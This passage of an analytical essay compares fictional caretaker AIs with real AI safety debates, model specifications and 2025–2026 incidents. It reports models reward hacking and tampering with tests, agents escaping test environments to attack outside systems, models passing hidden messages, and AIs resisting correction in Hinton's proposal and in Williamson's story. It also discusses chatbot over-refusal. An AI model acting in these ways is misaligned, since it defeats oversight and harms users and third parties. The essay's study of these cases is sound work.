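In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom uses the term *perverse instantiation* for wishes that go wrong in this way. His simplest example is the goal "Make us smile", which the machine achieves by paralysing people's faces into "constant beaming smiles" (quoted in Productivity Readers' *Superintelligence*, 2020).

The programmers might try to repair the goal by forbidding the machine to interfere with facial muscles, but it can then stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. If they give up on smiles and ask it to make people happy, it can put electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres. This outcome resembles that of the dreamers in Gunn's *The Joy Makers*, though Bostrom reaches it by correcting an instruction one loophole at a time.

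An explanation published by IEET, a think tank concerned with the ethics of new technology, suggests that the goal "make people smile" looks harmless at first because people think of jokes. Human biases and habits filter out other methods before anyone considers them. A machine without those filters would also consider paralysis. Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher, has objected that a machine clever enough to carry out such a plan would surely notice the mistake.

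Bostrom's example also assumes that the builders have done most things right. According to *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's summary of his chapter, such a failure needs an extremely competent machine, and people don't get a second try. Most software is too weak to fail so badly. Sledge's one mistake is permanent because he succeeded as an engineer.

Smiles had also come up in an earlier dispute between researchers. In 2001 the American computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed building machines whose basic emotion would be "unconditional love for all humans". They would learn to recognise happiness from faces, voices and body language, and act to increase it. Yudkowsky objected that a powerful machine trained this way might fill the galaxy with microscopic pictures of smiling faces. Hibbard answered that such a machine would recognise real expressions better than people do. They disagreed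 about how to train a machine, and neither man's argument depended on fiction.

Journalists have since applied Bostrom's term "perverse instantiation" to fiction that he didn't use. Popular Science's *How To Create Super-Intelligent Machines That Won’t Kill Us* suggests that he might use it for the plan of Ultron, the villain of an *Avengers* film, who decides to save the world by getting rid of humanity. The label fits well enough, but the comparison was made after Bostrom's book came out, so it can't show where he got the idea.

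### Williamson in the literature

Williamson seems to appear much less often than Asimov in the early writing on "friendly AI", Yudkowsky's name for AI that is safe and beneficial by design. When the film *I, Robot* came out in 2004, an institute Yudkowsky had co-founded launched a website called "3 Laws Unsafe", which argued that Asimov's laws were no basis for designing a real machine. The institute used a caretaker story directly, but mostly as a mistake to correct. Asimov was an obvious target because the public had heard of his laws and some people took them for a serious proposal.

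Researchers also wanted to distance themselves from films. In *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for policymakers, Eden (2016) credits some science fiction stories with adding to our understanding of AI's behaviour and risks. But he complains that critics of AI safety often attack the plot of *The Terminator* instead of the arguments. He says the real danger comes from machines that are indifferent rather than malevolent.

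This was a useful correction, but it hardly accounts for a machine like the humanoids. A reader who knows only Eden's two possibilities would probably call them indifferent, since they ignore most of what Underhill wants. Yet they notice him shivering in the car and ask if he is ill. They would easily pass a safety test that checked only whether a machine paid attention to people's welfare.

*Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (Scott and Yampolskiy, 2019) cites Williamson directly. The paper sorts dozens of AI failures by their consequences, how intentional they were, how hard they were to prevent and when in a product's life they arose. Most of the cases were real. In one, a company's automated system dismissed an employee by mistake and nobody could stop it. Fixing the error took three weeks, and by then the man didn't want to come back.

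A short section on imaginary failures describes Colossus as imprisoning humanity to end conflict, and says that VIKI and the robots in "With Folded Hands" have the same goal. The reference list includes "With Folded Hands", so the authors certainly knew of the story.

The codes that Scott and Yampolskiy give Colossus also fit Williamson's robots fairly well. They list harm to people's minds and emotions and to the life of the community, but no physical harm. Scott and Yampolskiy classify the failure as both negligent and intentional, and "intentional" can include someone who meant to do good. They trace part of the failure to the concept stage, when somebody should have asked whether the product was a good idea. Elsewhere they imagine a superintelligence that keeps people in "optimal physical condition but pessimal emotional state", which describes the people of Wing IV before the robots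 operate on them.

Grouping the three machines together loses some detail. Colossus kills thousands of people in the film, so "no physical harm" does not describe it. Sledge did build the humanoids to end war, but a robot whose only goal was to end war would have no reason to take away Aurora's sweets. Scott and Yampolskiy also have a code for problems that arise when people try to get rid of a product, and they note that a superintelligence might resist being retired. They don't apply that code to Colossus, which nobody can switch off. The citation shows that Williamson was known in the literature by 2019, but it is one sentence long and nothing else in the paper depends on it.

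### Hinton's AI mothers

In August 2025 a famous AI researcher proposed building something very like a caretaker machine on purpose. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a conference in Las Vegas that AI companies should give their systems "maternal instincts". Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models with ‘maternal instincts’*, reported his reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

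1. Any intelligent AI that acts in the world will soon want to stay alive and to gain more control, because both help with almost any other goal.
2. Once it is more intelligent than people, they won't be able to keep it under control by dominating it.
3. There is only one known case of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one, which is a baby controlling its mother.
4. So developers should build AI that cares for people as a mother does.
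5. Most such AIs would keep the instinct even if they could remove it, because they wouldn't want people to die.

"If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me," Hinton said. He had put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10% to 20%, so he was comparing his AI mothers with extinction, which is much worse than an overprotective parent.

The third step uses "control" in a weak sense. A baby's cry brings its mother, but she decides what to do. If the baby screams at a vaccination, a good mother still has it vaccinated. Underhill has about that much control over the humanoids, which come when he needs something but ignore him when he tells them to go away.

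The fifth step is more worrying, because it would preserve a bad instinct as well as a good one. Suppose the developers make the AI slightly too cautious. If it cares about people and believes its caution keeps them alive, it will resist anyone who tries to make it less cautious. Sledge met this resistance when he reached for the relays on Wing IV. Hinton later treated this permanence as an advantage, saying that people can dismiss an assistant but "you can't fire your mother" (quoted in Boran, 2026, *AI’s ‘maternal instinct’ reveals a narrow view of gender roles*).

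A human mother's authority ends when her child learns to manage alone and leaves home, and most mothers want this to happen. People would never catch up with Hinton's AI, so it might never decide that they were old enough. Hinton could reply that a good mother lets her children climb trees long before they are grown, and that a well-made AI would let people take risks too. That would be a fair answer, but it makes the proposal depend on getting the maternal instinct right in detail, which is as hard as writing a good directive.

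How much this matters depends on how bad one thinks permanent overprotection would be compared with extinction. Suppose, for illustration, that maternal instincts would cut the risk of extinction from 15% to 5% but add a 20% risk of permanent overprotection. They would be worth having only if permanent overprotection were less than half as bad as extinction. Hinton would presumably say it is, but Sledge, who thought futility worse than death, would refuse the trade.

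Most of the published criticism concerns other things. Boran, a technology columnist, calls the proposal sexist because it treats care as feminine and self-sacrifice as natural for women. She also thinks it distracts from the few companies that build AI and decide whom it serves. She thinks governance and accountability would do more good, and dismisses a safety plan that imagines the machine as a selfless carer as "fan fiction". She considers the idea of a maternal instinct doubtful even in people.

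She also cites the philosopher Paul Thagard, who argues that maternal care depends on chemistry and physiology that computers don't have. A computer could at best simulate it, and the simulation might not last once the machine's incentives changed. This is a good reason not to rely on the comparison with mothers, but it doesn't settle how an AI would behave. In "With Folded Hands," the humanoids' care never falters even though they have no hormones.

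Fei-Fei Li, a leading AI researcher and a friend of Hinton's, comes closest to Williamson's worry. According to Boran, Li publicly disagreed with Hinton and called for "human-centred AI" that preserves people's dignity and agency. A baby has dignity but very little agency, so an adult who wants to make decisions has reason to reject the baby's role that Hinton offers. Neither Li nor the other critics Boran describes ask what an AI mother would forbid.

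### What companies tell their models about paternalism

AI companies already face a small version of this question because people ask chatbots for help with risky things. The companies' written instructions to their models now discuss paternalism fairly directly.

Anthropic publishes a document it calls a constitution for its Claude models. The January 2026 version says Claude should care about people's long-term wellbeing, not just what they want in the moment, but it also calls paternalism and moralising disrespectful. When someone wants help with a legal activity that endangers only themselves, Claude should weigh their welfare against their autonomy and generally favour autonomy. The constitution treats reliance on Claude as acceptable if the person would approve of it on reflection. This addresses the fear of enfeeblement while still letting people get help with tasks such as programming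 without having to learn to do them.

Anthropic's rule would have favored Aurora Underhill, since eating a plate of sweets is legal and endangers only her. The word "generally" allows exceptions, and so does the weighing itself. In the earlier example of a woman who wants to drive along the coast, the humanoids give a death infinite weight, while Anthropic's rule in effect gives it a finite weight. A model still has to judge how large the danger is and whether anyone else is at risk.

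OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, describes the assistant as a tool for empowering people and aims for as much user autonomy as safety allows. If a user seems to be acting against their own long-term goals, the assistant may say so briefly and should then respect the user's decision. In December 2025 OpenAI added principles for teenagers that put their safety ahead of other aims, such as freedom to explore ideas. The system therefore has to estimate which users are teenagers, and an adult mistaken for a teenager will be treated as one.

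Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models in September 2026. The draft puts human control above finishing a task, so a model should fail at a task rather than work around a rule. The humanoids have the opposite priorities, since they guard people whatever anyone tells them. If the Central had followed the draft's priorities, Sledge could have gone back to Wing IV and corrected his directive.

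Microsoft's rule about human control might not have helped Underhill, however, because he never had the authority to give the humanoids orders. If the people in charge of them had wanted him kept safe at any cost, perfectly obedient machines would still have taken the knobs off his doors. Sledge resisted human control because he was afraid of who might get it. A safe caretaker would need both Microsoft's rule, which protects people from machines that disobey, and rules about autonomy like Anthropic's and OpenAI's, which protect the person being looked after.

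None of this shows that the companies were thinking of Williamson. They had more immediate reasons to discourage paternalism, since customers dislike lectures and needless refusals. Anthropic's constitution mentions the robots of science fiction, but mainly to tell Claude that it needn't see itself as one. Anthropic trains its models on the document, and researchers have begun to measure how such texts affect a model's behaviour.

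### Silverberg and Optimus

In a 2024 column for *Asimov's Science Fiction*, the American science fiction writer Robert Silverberg called Williamson's "With Folded Hands" "probably the best story ever written about robots". He suggested that Optimus, the human-shaped robot Tesla is developing, was a real version of Williamson's humanoids, including their worst drawbacks.

Deseret News reports that Tesla has since decided to stop making two of its popular cars so that it can concentrate on its Optimus robot. A robot made by Unitree, a Chinese competitor, became famous in 2025 when it malfunctioned on video and seemed to attack its handlers.

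Silverberg's comparison works well for the sales pitch, since Tesla, like the Humanoid Institute, promises a machine in human form that will take over chores nobody enjoys. It works less well for the danger, because the Unitree robot alarmed people by going wrong, while the humanoids never malfunction. Tesla also plans to sell its robots, so a family that dislikes one can switch it off. The humanoids are dangerous because one brain controls them all, their directive is permanent, and they have taken over the police and the banks by the time anyone complains. None of this requires a human body, so software that ran a city's hospitals and courts would be closer to the Central than a robot that folds laundry would be.

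The comparison would be better if millions of households had such robots and one company could update them all overnight. Even then, people would have to fear the company's aims as well as the robots' actions.

### Lepore on misreading

In *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State*, published in August 2026, the historian Jill Lepore describes a system in which machines owned by corporations govern people without their consent. She says the men building this system read a lot of science fiction but misunderstood it, "reading cautionary tales as instruction manuals" (quoted in a Business Standard review, 2026).

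Lepore thinks fiction helped to inspire the machines, whereas Wiener and Bostrom used it to warn against them. In *Silicon Valley reads a lot of science fiction*, an interview with Scientific American, she calls some of the older stories terrifyingly prescient and names "The Machine Stops" as her favourite. She complains that technology leaders read Robert Heinlein and Asimov, whom she calls libertarians, when they should read Octavia Butler, Ursula Le Guin and Ted Chiang.

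She takes her main argument from Chiang, who wrote that the modern corporation already pursues a single goal without pity or remorse, as the paperclip machine does. On this view, technology leaders who fear such a machine are describing their own companies, and AI would behave that way only because corporations had programmed it to.

Chiang's argument about corporations explains several caretaker stories well. Mrs. Davis pursues customer satisfaction for a restaurant chain, and CelestAI converts galaxies into a simulated pony world because of a contract with Hasbro. The argument explains "With Folded Hands" less well. Nobody owns the humanoids or profits from them, and Sledge built them out of guilt after a war. A charity or a government could make his mistake just as easily. If Chiang's argument were complete, taking AI away from corporations would remove the danger, but Williamson's story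 gives some reason to doubt that.

Lepore reads the fiction a little loosely. Asimov is an odd choice as a libertarian, since in "The Evitable Conflict" four computers plan the entire world economy and Susan Calvin ends up delighted with them. Technology leaders also read more than Heinlein and Asimov. Several love Banks, who defended planned economies, though Lepore could fairly answer that they must have misread him too. She may be right about how they read, but a list of favourite books is weak evidence of why anyone founded a company, and money and curiosity would probably have been reason enough.

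She also sees signs that the system is failing. In 2026, voters in many parts of the United States turned against politicians who had approved large data centres for AI, and Scientific American quotes her as hearing "the screaming of the brakes". In the stories, she says, the machine always meets natural limits to its growth and eventually stops. But Forster's Machine stops because nobody alive knows how to mend it, not because it runs out of anything. Unlike the American voters, Vashti and her neighbours never think of voting against it.

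## Where the stories mislead

Lepore accuses technology leaders of misreading science fiction, but careful readers can also come away from caretaker stories with wrong ideas about AI. Some of the machines are brilliant engineers that can't understand an ordinary sentence. Most follow one directive for ever, and they do harm by looking after people too well. The plots also tend to need a single machine, a day when it takes over, and a survivor who regrets it. These features make for good fiction, and some of them may also be true of real AI.

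### The Maverick Nanny

In a 2012 article for *The New Yorker*, the psychologist Gary Marcus imagined an all-powerful computer with orders to maximise human pleasure, which might put everyone on a dopamine drip. Loosemore, in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, argues that such a machine would be too confused to be dangerous. His argument has roughly six steps:

1. The Nanny is supposed to be intelligent enough to overpower humanity.
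2. Anything that intelligent knows that its own reasoning can go wrong.
3. When people everywhere protest against the drip, the Nanny has overwhelming evidence that its plan comes from a mistake in its programming.
4. It goes ahead anyway, so its designers must have built it to treat its conclusions as beyond doubt. Loosemore calls this the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility".
5. The Nanny therefore knows that it is fallible but has to act as if it weren't.
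6. A machine that could ignore so large a contradiction would have ignored others all through its development, and would never have become intelligent enough to overpower anybody.

Loosemore expects a machine with this flaw to notice it and suggest a better design long before anyone lets it administer dopamine. He adds that nobody has built a human-level AI of the rigid, logical kind the scenario assumes, while about seven billion people are working examples of a different kind of mind. People choose a plan by weighing many small considerations at once, so one bad premise can't easily override the rest.

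The argument depends mostly on its sixth step. Suppose the Nanny makes a blunder as bad as the drip in one decision in a hundred. The chance that it makes 1,000 decisions without one is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000, so it would never reach the stage of outwitting humanity. But this assumes that the blunders occur in every kind of decision. If only the goal is wrong, the Nanny could design factories and win arguments for years without a mistake, because neither task depends on having the right goal.

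A wrong goal may also stay hidden while the machine is weak. The AI in Yudkowsky's dispute with Hibbard eventually fills the galaxy with smiling faces. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, another version of Loosemore's essay, quotes Yudkowsky's remark that this AI "appears to work fine during development". Until it can make its own faces, it has to please people to get smiles, so its makers see only a helpful machine.

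Loosemore's remedy is code that makes the machine check with its programmers before it acts. Yudkowsky had considered such a check and suggested that the machine might rewire the programmers to say yes. Loosemore asks why the machine would rewire them before asking permission. To do so, it would have to rank efficiency above the check, and its designers could rank the check higher.

This is a good answer to that plot, but it wouldn't have saved anyone from CelestAI, which always asks for consent and makes sure people say yes.

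### A genie that knows but doesn't care

*Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a reply in the discussion of Loosemore's essay, begins by answering no. It says Yudkowsky expects the Nanny to listen to the protests, understand them and change its beliefs. The Nanny would learn that people hate the drip and that its programmers regret what they wrote, but it would act the same way because they programmed it to make people happy, not to do what they want.

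Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the same point in an essay about a genie that knows what people meant but doesn't care. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023) explains that the genie cares a great deal about the goal its makers gave it, but not about what they intended by it. Bensinger also pointed out that the programmers have to write the goal before any machine is clever enough to help them, and that the finished machine acts on what they wrote, however well it comes to understand them.

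Barnett quotes an example from one of MIRI's research plans. People who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction don't then object to contraceptives. They understand where the desire came from and still want what they wanted before.

Another participant in the discussion thought Loosemore had misnamed his doctrine. A machine can doubt all its beliefs and still never doubt its goal, because a goal isn't a belief that evidence could prove wrong. If the Nanny's goal is to make people's brain chemistry match a recorded sample, a speech about true happiness can't show that it has misread the goal, though it might still accept advice on how to match the sample.

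Loosemore answered that his doctrine already covered a machine that recognizes its plan is foolish but is compelled to carry it out. He agreed that some designs would behave this way, but thought they would be just as foolish in everything else and never become very capable. He preferred to give the machine many constraints drawn from context instead of a supreme goal. The critic who had questioned him about goals could still ask what would make the machine obey those constraints, and neither man persuaded the other.

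The better caretaker stories don't depend on the machine misunderstanding anything. Williamson's humanoids understand Underhill well, and the AI in "Failed Utopia #4-2" knows what its inventor should have asked for. Loosemore could still argue that a machine so rigid would never have become so clever, but he couldn't argue that these machines misunderstand language.

Mrs. Davis is harder to defend. Its AI talks people all over the world through their problems, yet mistakes the "Holy Grail" in a restaurant manual for a real cup. A program with that much experience of conversation would recognize a figure of speech.

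### What language models changed

When Marcus and Loosemore wrote, no machine could hold a sensible conversation about what people want, but language models now do so easily. Barnett argues that this should have changed more minds at MIRI than it did. He distinguishes the task of describing what people value, in a form that others can read and use, from the task of making a machine pursue it. He says MIRI's researchers used to call both tasks hard, and that GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, had gone a long way towards doing the first about as well as an ordinary person.

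Barnett's example comes from a 2017 talk by Nate Soares of MIRI. Soares used the Disney film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go. Barnett doesn't expect AI systems to fail dramatically at tasks like that one. Anyone who asks a chatbot how full the cauldron should be will get a sensible answer.

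Yudkowsky replied that since 1996 he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. He said the hard part was getting what people would approve of into the machine's goals. Another commenter suggested, as a compromise, that a single line of code telling the machine to ask GPT what is good might replace a long definition of human values. A sceptic answered that a line of code could just as easily tell the machine to dial a random phone number and ask whoever picked up. Others objected that a stranger on the phone would lack context and think slowly, whereas a language model could be part of the machine's own reasoning.

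Barnett has the stronger argument on one point. The inventor in "Failed Utopia #4-2" could have used a language model with ordinary moral sense to check each of the AI's plans, and it would surely have objected to sending Helen to another planet. But Yudkowsky is right that the check would help only if the AI making the plans had to accept the answer.

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, soon published evidence about that second task. Its report *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that got impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or interfering with the set-up. The models showed awareness that users didn't want this, and they rejected cheating when METR asked them about it.

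*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero 2026), a review for MIRI, reproduces figures from a METR experiment in which changing the instructions did little to stop a model from cheating. With the original instructions, the model cheated in 80% of attempts. Adding "Please do not cheat" left the figure at 80%. Asking it to use only methods the task's designer probably intended raised the figure to 95%, and a plea on behalf of Alzheimer's research lowered it to 70%. Some of these differences may be chance.

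So a machine that knows what people mean and does something else is no longer just a thought experiment. This counts against Loosemore's sixth step, because these models were among the most capable of their time and still ignored a plain conflict between the request and what they were doing. He was right about ordinary misunderstandings, though, and could fairly add that people caught the models cheating. Bensinger and Yudkowsky were right that understanding isn't enough, but their example was a machine with a badly written goal, and nobody had written these models a goal that told them to cheat.

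### One goal for ever

Everything CelestAI does, from introducing David to Butterscotch to killing whole species, follows from a single directive. "Friendship is Optimal is Science Fiction", a November 2023 essay on Fimfiction, a site for fan fiction about the cartoon, mainly argues that real AI systems look nothing like CelestAI.

This is correct as a description of how developers build AI. They train a language model to predict text, then reward it for good answers, and nobody types in a goal for it to maximise at any stage. Companies' documents for their models also ask them to weigh several considerations, whereas the humanoids had a single line of instruction. *Another argument against utility-centric alignment paradigms* goes further, suggesting that many very high estimates of the chance of disaster come from a way of thinking in which people could barely conceive of an advanced AI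 that wasn't a paperclip maximiser. It allows that today's systems might have hidden goals that become dangerous later.

Training can produce something like a goal even if nobody writes one. The US standards agency NIST explains that developers must design training tasks carefully, or models will settle on unintended solutions that earn a high reward. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. Rogero recalls an early program that played a boat-racing game by driving in circles to collect bonuses and never finished the race.

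A made-up example shows how fast a habit of cheating can grow. Suppose developers want working software, and they reward a model whenever its code passes an automatic test. The model works honestly in 90% of attempts and passes in 30% of those. In the other 10% it tampers with the test, which succeeds 90% of the time. Out of 1,000 attempts, 270 honest ones and 90 dishonest ones earn a reward, so cheating accounts for a quarter of the successes. If each new round of attempts copies the mix of successes from the round before, cheating will account for half of the successes in the next round and three quarters in the one after that.

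Agents in 2026 behaved rather like this. According to Rogero, the coding company Cursor had a model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a programming test, and the model judged that Claude had looked up a known solution in 63% of the successful ones. When developers block one way of cheating, agents often search for another. In July 2026 several OpenAI models got out of a test environment and attacked outside computer systems, apparently to cheat on the tests they were taking.

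An agent that goes to such lengths for a score is acting as an optimizer, at least until the task ends. The Fimfiction essay's claim therefore fits the chatbots of 2023 better than the agents of 2026. The claim still isn't wrong, because CelestAI wants the same thing in every conversation for hundreds of millions of years, while an agent that cheats on a programming test may give the next user honest advice. The evidence is also mixed on whether more capable models cheat more often. Rogero cites two studies in which they generally did, though each found an exception in one company's models, and a third study that found the opposite.

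Stories in which an inventor writes one bad sentence mislead most about the remedy, because they suggest that a better sentence would have been enough. In 2026 several versions of ChatGPT began to mention goblins and gremlins unusually often. OpenAI traced the habit to a training signal meant to encourage a "nerdy" personality, which happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures. Nobody could have found this mistake by reading the model's instructions. Mrs. Davis, with its wings and expiration dates left over from a restaurant app, resembles this case more than the humanoids do.

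Writers still have a good reason to use a single directive. A reader who knows the humanoids' whole instruction can trace the missing doorknobs back to it, much as a physics student can learn about motion from a frictionless slope. The lesson about proxies applies equally well to a test score. But a reader who expects to find a written directive will look in the wrong place.

### Too much care or too little

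The humanoids are far too careful, whereas the AI agents that caused the most alarm in the summer of 2026 were not careful enough. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests of the models' hacking skills.

In a later assessment, Anthropic explained that testers had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the open internet. The models also ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its released models. Even so, Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. *A New Claude's Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm*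 (Paganini, 2026) calls the report one of the year's more uncomfortable self-assessments by a major AI company.

The humanoids would probably have done better than the Claude models. They guard everyone, including strangers who never asked for it, and they would have stopped at the first sign that somebody might get hurt. The Claude models were pursuing a task and had too little concern for people outside it. This makes them more like the paperclip maker than any caretaker machine, though on a far smaller scale.

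Companies also face complaints that their chatbots look after users too little. In October 2026 eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI. They allege that it presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and in some cases failed to discourage suicide. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users. The courts have not yet ruled. The humanoids would not face this complaint, because they would take away any phone that put its user at risk.

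A chatbot that encourages someone's delusions resembles the fictional characters that tell people what they want to hear, such as CelestAI and the Others in *Pluribus*. A reader guided only by Williamson's story would watch for machines that forbid things and miss one that does harm by agreeing with people.

Chatbots can also be overprotective. They sometimes refuse harmless requests, which is probably the nearest thing in ordinary use to Aurora's confiscated sweets. The same product can have both this fault, which Williamson wrote about, and the failure to protect people over which the attorneys general are suing. Suppose a million people ask a chatbot about medicines and 100 of them are in danger of harming themselves. A filter that stops 90% of dangerous requests and 5% of harmless ones will protect 90 people, miss 10 and refuse 49,995 who were in no danger. A stricter filter would miss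 fewer people in danger but refuse more harmless requests.

The best defence of the stories is that they are about machines with power over people. A man whose chatbot refuses to discuss his tablets can ask a pharmacist or try another chatbot, but Underhill can't go anywhere else. So the fact that chatbots haven't imprisoned anyone in comfort is weak evidence of what a very cautious system would do if it ran the hospitals and the roads.

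Lawsuits may also push companies towards the humanoids' mistake. A family can sue when a child is harmed, but the man with the tablets will probably just be annoyed. Hospitals that keep patients still to avoid falls are responding to a similar imbalance. Commercial pressure works the other way, since people stop using products that refuse too much. For now the two pressures roughly balance, but they wouldn't if people had only one provider.

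### Survivors, a single machine and a day to remember

In "The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence" (2007), Yudkowsky complained that people who hear about advanced AI immediately bring up films such as *The Terminator*, as if they were records of real events. A forecaster can say that one outcome is more likely than another, but a novelist has to choose one and describe it in detail. Those details make the outcome easier to imagine but less likely to happen exactly that way. Even someone who knows that a film is invented may start from its plot when predicting the future and adjust too little.

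His warning also applies to his own side's fiction. People survive in caretaker stories because a plot usually needs somebody to follow. Suppose that powerful AI goes wrong in 100 possible futures, killing everybody in 80 and keeping people in comfortable captivity in the other 20. If writers can make a novel out of half the captivity futures but only one in 40 of the extinction futures, they will write 10 novels about captivity and 2 about extinction. A reader who judged the odds by counting novels would think captivity five times as likely as extinction, when it is only a quarter as likely. Campbell got round the need for human survivors in "The Last Evolution" by having a machine tell the story.

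Plots are also simpler with one machine. The humanoids have the Central, and CelestAI prevents anyone from building a rival. In *Godseed*, an early attack on fears about AI, Özkural (2014) considers it very unlikely that one laboratory could get so far ahead of the others, and expects the whole world to help develop the technology. So far, events have been closer to his prediction than to Iceman's story. In the summer of 2026, models from both OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside systems during tests. This suggests that having several developers doesn't help much if their models share the same fault, although no single directive governed all of them.

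Many stories also have a clear moment of takeover. Prime Intellect gains control of matter in one night, and the AI in "Failed Utopia #4-2" takes about three hours. Real incidents have been much harder to notice. Rogero reports that OpenAI's models exploited an internal software system for more than two months, at first to pass messages to each other, and that the company found out only when the system crashed. Anthropic's automated search of 141,000 transcripts missed one of its four break-ins, according to Infosecurity Magazine, and a wider search of 481 million found no more.

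"With Folded Hands" does better here than most of the stories that followed. Underhill could name the afternoon he first saw the humanoids' shop, but not the day the town could no longer send them away. The bank, the police and the court each made a separate, fairly reasonable decision. Forster's "The Machine Stops" has no moment of takeover.

Özkural turns the point about details into an argument against the danger itself. He says the danger depends on a long chain of assumptions, so it must be very improbable even if each one sounds plausible. If five independent steps each have a 50% chance, all five will happen about 3% of the time, but at 90% each the figure is 59%, so the result depends heavily on the numbers. Some of the assumptions he lists also aren't needed for the danger to be real. For example, he includes the assumption that a dictatorship run by the United Nations with the help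 of AI is plausible, which is relevant only to one proposed remedy.

He makes a related mistake about AI autonomy. He argues that AI need not be an agent, since a program that only answers questions would be just as intelligent, and that the simplest way to stay safe is to avoid giving machines autonomy. That was sensible advice in 2014, but companies have since invested heavily in building agents because customers want work done as well as explained.

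The chain argument is much stronger against a particular story than against the general risk. For CelestAI to come about, one company must get far ahead, its AI must have a fixed goal, the goal must include people's values, and the AI must need their consent. If each condition had an independent one in five chance, the chance of all four would be 1 in 625, so it makes little sense to plan for that exact scenario. But a caring machine could take away people's freedom in many other ways, and the chance that at least one of them happens is larger than the chance of any particular one.

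### What one story can prove

A story can show that something is possible without showing that it is likely. Somebody in 1946 might have believed that a robot is safe as long as it means well and never breaks down. "With Folded Hands" is a counterexample, and one is enough to refute a claim about all robots. Nozick's experience machine is also a counterexample, so the rarity of such machines is no objection to it.

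This defence works only if the story makes sense. An author can hide a gap in the argument behind an invented force. Prime Intellect takes over because its chips turn out to let it move matter at will, so Williams's novel can't show that a computer with ordinary chips could do the same. It can still show why a life in which nothing has lasting consequences might be unbearable, since Caroline's misery doesn't depend on how the chips work.

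Loosemore complained that the Nanny fails this test because it combines great intelligence with an error that no intelligent machine would make. But METR observed real models that knew what users wanted and did something else, which is better evidence that the combination is possible than any story had given.

Stories are also evidence about the people who wrote them. *Justice for Dr. Pulaski* (ADH, 2026), a blog post named after a doctor in *Star Trek* who distrusts the android Data, argues that science fiction often comments on its own time more than it forecasts the future. Lem's Phools starve beside full warehouses because Lem was writing about capitalism, and "With Folded Hands," in which Sledge's planet destroys itself, was published within two years of Hiroshima, so neither detail is evidence about AI.

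ADH asks how the genre got people's reactions to AI so wrong. A typical novel would have had older, conservative people fear AI and progressives defend it, but he finds something closer to the reverse in the United States of 2026. He also says a novelist would have made mathematicians delighted by AI's discoveries, but many are furious.

Williamson, at least, is an exception to this last point. Gay Underhill, who gave up the violin, would have understood the mathematicians. But almost everybody in Two Rivers accepts the humanoids within days, while American voters have turned down data centres across the country. The story may underestimate how many people would refuse a free trial, or the voters may change their minds when they are offered one.

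In *Noosphere89's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter Noosphere89 credits fan fiction, including *Friendship is Optimal*, with a major influx of people worried about AI, and says that much of the writing about AI doom itself reads like good fan fiction. If he is right, many people saw a vivid picture of the danger before they saw any estimate of its likelihood, which is the order Yudkowsky warned about. They may still be right to worry, and they can check their fears against the transcripts of what the models did.

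## Measured effects on readers and on AI models

Noosphere89's remark about fan fiction is one person's impression of how a community grew. Researchers have measured the effects of fiction and other writing about AI more carefully, and have found some, both on people who watch or read science fiction and on language models trained on writing about AI. But they almost never separate caretaker machines from other fictional AI, such as killer robots.

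### Eight hopes and fears

*Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019) reported an online survey of 1,078 people, weighted to represent the UK population. Respondents who had heard of AI saw eight short claims about what it might do, four expressing hopes and four expressing fears. Cave and Dihal had worked out these hopes and fears in an earlier article about how English-language stories imagine intelligent machines.

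Several of the claims could be the premise of a caretaker story. "Ease" meant that AI might simplify daily life because people could ask computers to do more tasks. "Obsolescence" meant that people might rely too much on machines, which would remove the need for humans in jobs, relationships and socialising. "Gratification" meant that AI might become the perfect friend, "ready to meet our every desire", and "alienation" meant that it might meet those desires so well that people preferred it to each other. "Uprising" meant that computers might become more powerful than people.

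Cave and colleagues asked people to rate each claim from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited), and counted scores of 1 to 3 as concerned and 8 to 10 as excited. People also rated each claim's likelihood on a similar scale.

| Claim | Had heard of it | Excited | Concerned | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ease | 53% | 29% | 13% | 48% |
| Obsolescence | 55% | 8% | 51% | 35% |
| Gratification | 16% | 11% | 30% | 18% |
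| Alienation | 20% | 8% | 51% | 18% |
| Uprising | 44% | 7% | 45% | 30% |

The first two claims describe much the same machine, one that does people's tasks for them, but four times as many people were concerned when the wording included what they might lose. The humanoids' booklet advertises ease with a woman leaving a typewriter for the beach, but leaves out the possibility that people will become obsolete.

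Cave and colleagues intended gratification as a hope and worded it positively, but nearly three times as many people were concerned about it as were excited, perhaps because they foresaw the consequences of having a perfect friend. Writers of caretaker stories count on this reaction, but the survey can't show that anyone learned it from a story. When asked to describe AI to a friend, only 14 people mentioned fiction. They named only films and television series, and one person named *I, Robot*, the film featuring VIKI.

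The definition of obsolescence also overlaps with alienation, which Cave and colleagues call an oversight. People who feared losing a job and people who feared losing friends could have objected to the same sentence, so nobody can tell how much of the 51% came from each fear.

None of the eight claims describes a machine that protects people against their will. The uprising claim comes closest, but it does not specify what the computers would do with their power. About 62% of respondents did not feel able to influence how AI develops.

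### Killer robots

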